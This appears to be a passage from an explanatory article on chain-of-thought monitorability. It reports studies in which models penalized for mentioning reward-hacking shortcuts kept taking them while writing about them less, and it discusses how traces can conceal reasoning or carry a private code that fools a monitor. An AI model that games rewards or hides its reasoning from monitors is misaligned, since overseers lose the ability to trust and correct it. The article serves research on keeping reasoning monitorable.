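The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that reinforcement learning lowered controllability in a March 2026 OpenAI study, but Korbak says controllability rose during Astra's training. Pachocki suggests that traces are changing partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training meant for the messages may also shape the reasoning.

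High controllability makes the style of a trace weaker evidence, though it doesn't make an ordinary trace misleading. If a model can write hesitantly or confidently on request, a confident tone may reflect its training or instructions more than the strength of its argument. Such a model could also deliberately conceal some of its reasoning.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that lets it earn a reward without doing the task. For example, it may write a program that prints the expected test results instead of calculating them. Developers penalize the shortcuts they detect. But if they also penalize reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid that penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

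Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google says that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

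The model took 26% more shortcuts by the end, but its reasoning contained 61% less shortcut-related language, so anyone who judged it by that language would have thought it had improved greatly. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The language presumably fell by much more than 10% because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

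To see what this does to the value of a trace, assume that 20% of solutions used a shortcut at the start, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken. Google's percentages then imply the following:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that use a shortcut | 20.0% | 25.2% |
| Solutions that use one without mentioning it | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Traces that mention no shortcut | 82.2% | 84.0% |
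| Chance of a shortcut when the trace mentions none | 2.7% | 10.9% |

Clean traces become slightly more common, but each one is about four times as likely to come with a shortcut. Similarly, if training penalizes visible mistakes or doubts, you can't tell from a tidy trace alone whether the model reasons well or has only stopped writing down its mistakes and doubts.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. Language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already shown in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model trained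 against a judge of its reasoning can keep the unwanted behavior and write about it less clearly.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed its reasoning to the training signal. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. The percentage doesn't show how much the model's visible reasoning changed, since that also depends on what the signal rewarded.

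Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes direct pressure on it, but training on answers alone can still make it more or less revealing. In the hint tests by Chen, Benton and colleagues, rewarding right answers made models acknowledge the hints somewhat more often, up to a point. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also presents more informative reasoning as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rewarding only the output can make reasoning less revealing, even on tasks outside the training.

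### Shorter traces

Developers can save money by shortening traces, because every thinking token uses computing time. To measure what readers lose when traces are shorter, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with a reward that favored short reasoning as long as the answer was right. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can understand it without help). The combined score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a trace with a coverage of 1 and a legibility of 4 scores 2.

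| Questions | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses are small relative to how much the traces shrank. On GPQA Diamond, the average trace went from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by about 8%. This fits the evidence that much of a long trace comes after the answer has settled. But the judge could rate only whether the written argument seemed complete, and a short trace could still seem complete if the model had started to do some steps internally.

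The combined score doesn't separate missing steps from unclear language. Anwar and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of coverage, so it is better evidence that compressed traces omit steps than that they become unreadable. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer traces are typically more informative. Reinforcement learning can make traces harder to read, as DeepSeek's developers found when their model's early traces mixed several languages. But the score table doesn't show that shortening traces has this effect.

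### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues then tried to make reasoning traces more informative through further training. They rewarded each trace for its mutual information with the output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. The method needs no human labels, and because no judge scores the reasoning, the model has no particular judge it can learn to satisfy.

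For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each with its own answer. The training program then calculates how probable each answer would be after each of the traces:

reward = (1/L) × ln(p(answer given its own trace) / average p(answer given each trace in the group))

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose the model writes four traces, and one answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others. The average is 30%, so the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 80% after all four traces, the average would also be 80% and the logarithm would be zero. A model that gives the same answer regardless of its trace can't earn reward this way.

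The training treats the most informative quarter of traces in each group alike, which concentrates the pressure on the less informative ones. A second rule penalizes changes in which answers follow from a given trace, to discourage the model from developing a private code. For example, the model could learn to start its traces with "Okay" when it was going to answer A and "Let me see" when it was going to answer B. The traces would then predict the answers perfectly, but a reader would learn nothing from them. Because "Okay" didn't lead to A before the training, the rule would penalize the model for creating that link.

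The clearest test was on the traces that compression had shortened. The researchers started from the model after 200 steps of compression and measured how much of the lost score came back and how much of the reduction in length remained.

| Questions | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the first two sets, the model recovered much more of the score than it gave up in savings. On AIME, it gave up 27.5% of the savings to recover 23.6% of the score, which is no better than one might get by compressing less.

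Another test used a small coding model that earlier training had taught to leave its shortcuts out of the trace. Before the new training, 86.3% of its solutions used a shortcut, and a judge that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of those. Afterward, 26.6% used a shortcut, and the judge caught 37.4% of those, with few false alarms. Most of the improvement in the code came from changes in the traces, since the earlier version would also have written correct code after the new traces. So the training mainly replaced bad solutions with better ones, but it also made the remaining shortcuts easier to detect, though the judge still missed most of them.

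The method also helped with models whose traces had not been damaged. A small judge model read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. The method raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and by 3 to 5 points on two similar benchmarks.

Anwar and colleagues also used Du and colleagues' resampling method to check whether more traces contained reasoning that affected the answer. On a set of ethical judgments, the share of traces with at least one influential passage rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue favoring one answer. These increases are weak evidence because the 95% intervals overlap widely and the traces had roughly doubled in length, which gives each one more chances to contain such a passage.

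Even if the reward works as intended, it may not improve what a particular reader cares about. Let O be the output, Z the trace and X the prompt, and let Y be some property of the output, such as whether it contains a shortcut. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced the objective, divides the mutual information I into two parts:

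I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is what the trace reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. Training raises the total, but the entire increase could come from the second part. The paper shows that training can't reduce the first part if it only ever adds information to traces, but acknowledges that training may not work that way. It also warns that a model could maximize the reward by copying its answer into the trace.

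The reward also doesn't require a trace to show why the model favors its answer. In the earlier example of the professor's hint, the one-sided argument already predicts the answer very well, so the model would gain little by mentioning the professor. In the test on ethical judgments, the model chose the answer the cue favored about as often after the training as before. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through later training, and whether they would appear in stronger models whose traces have unintentionally become less informative.
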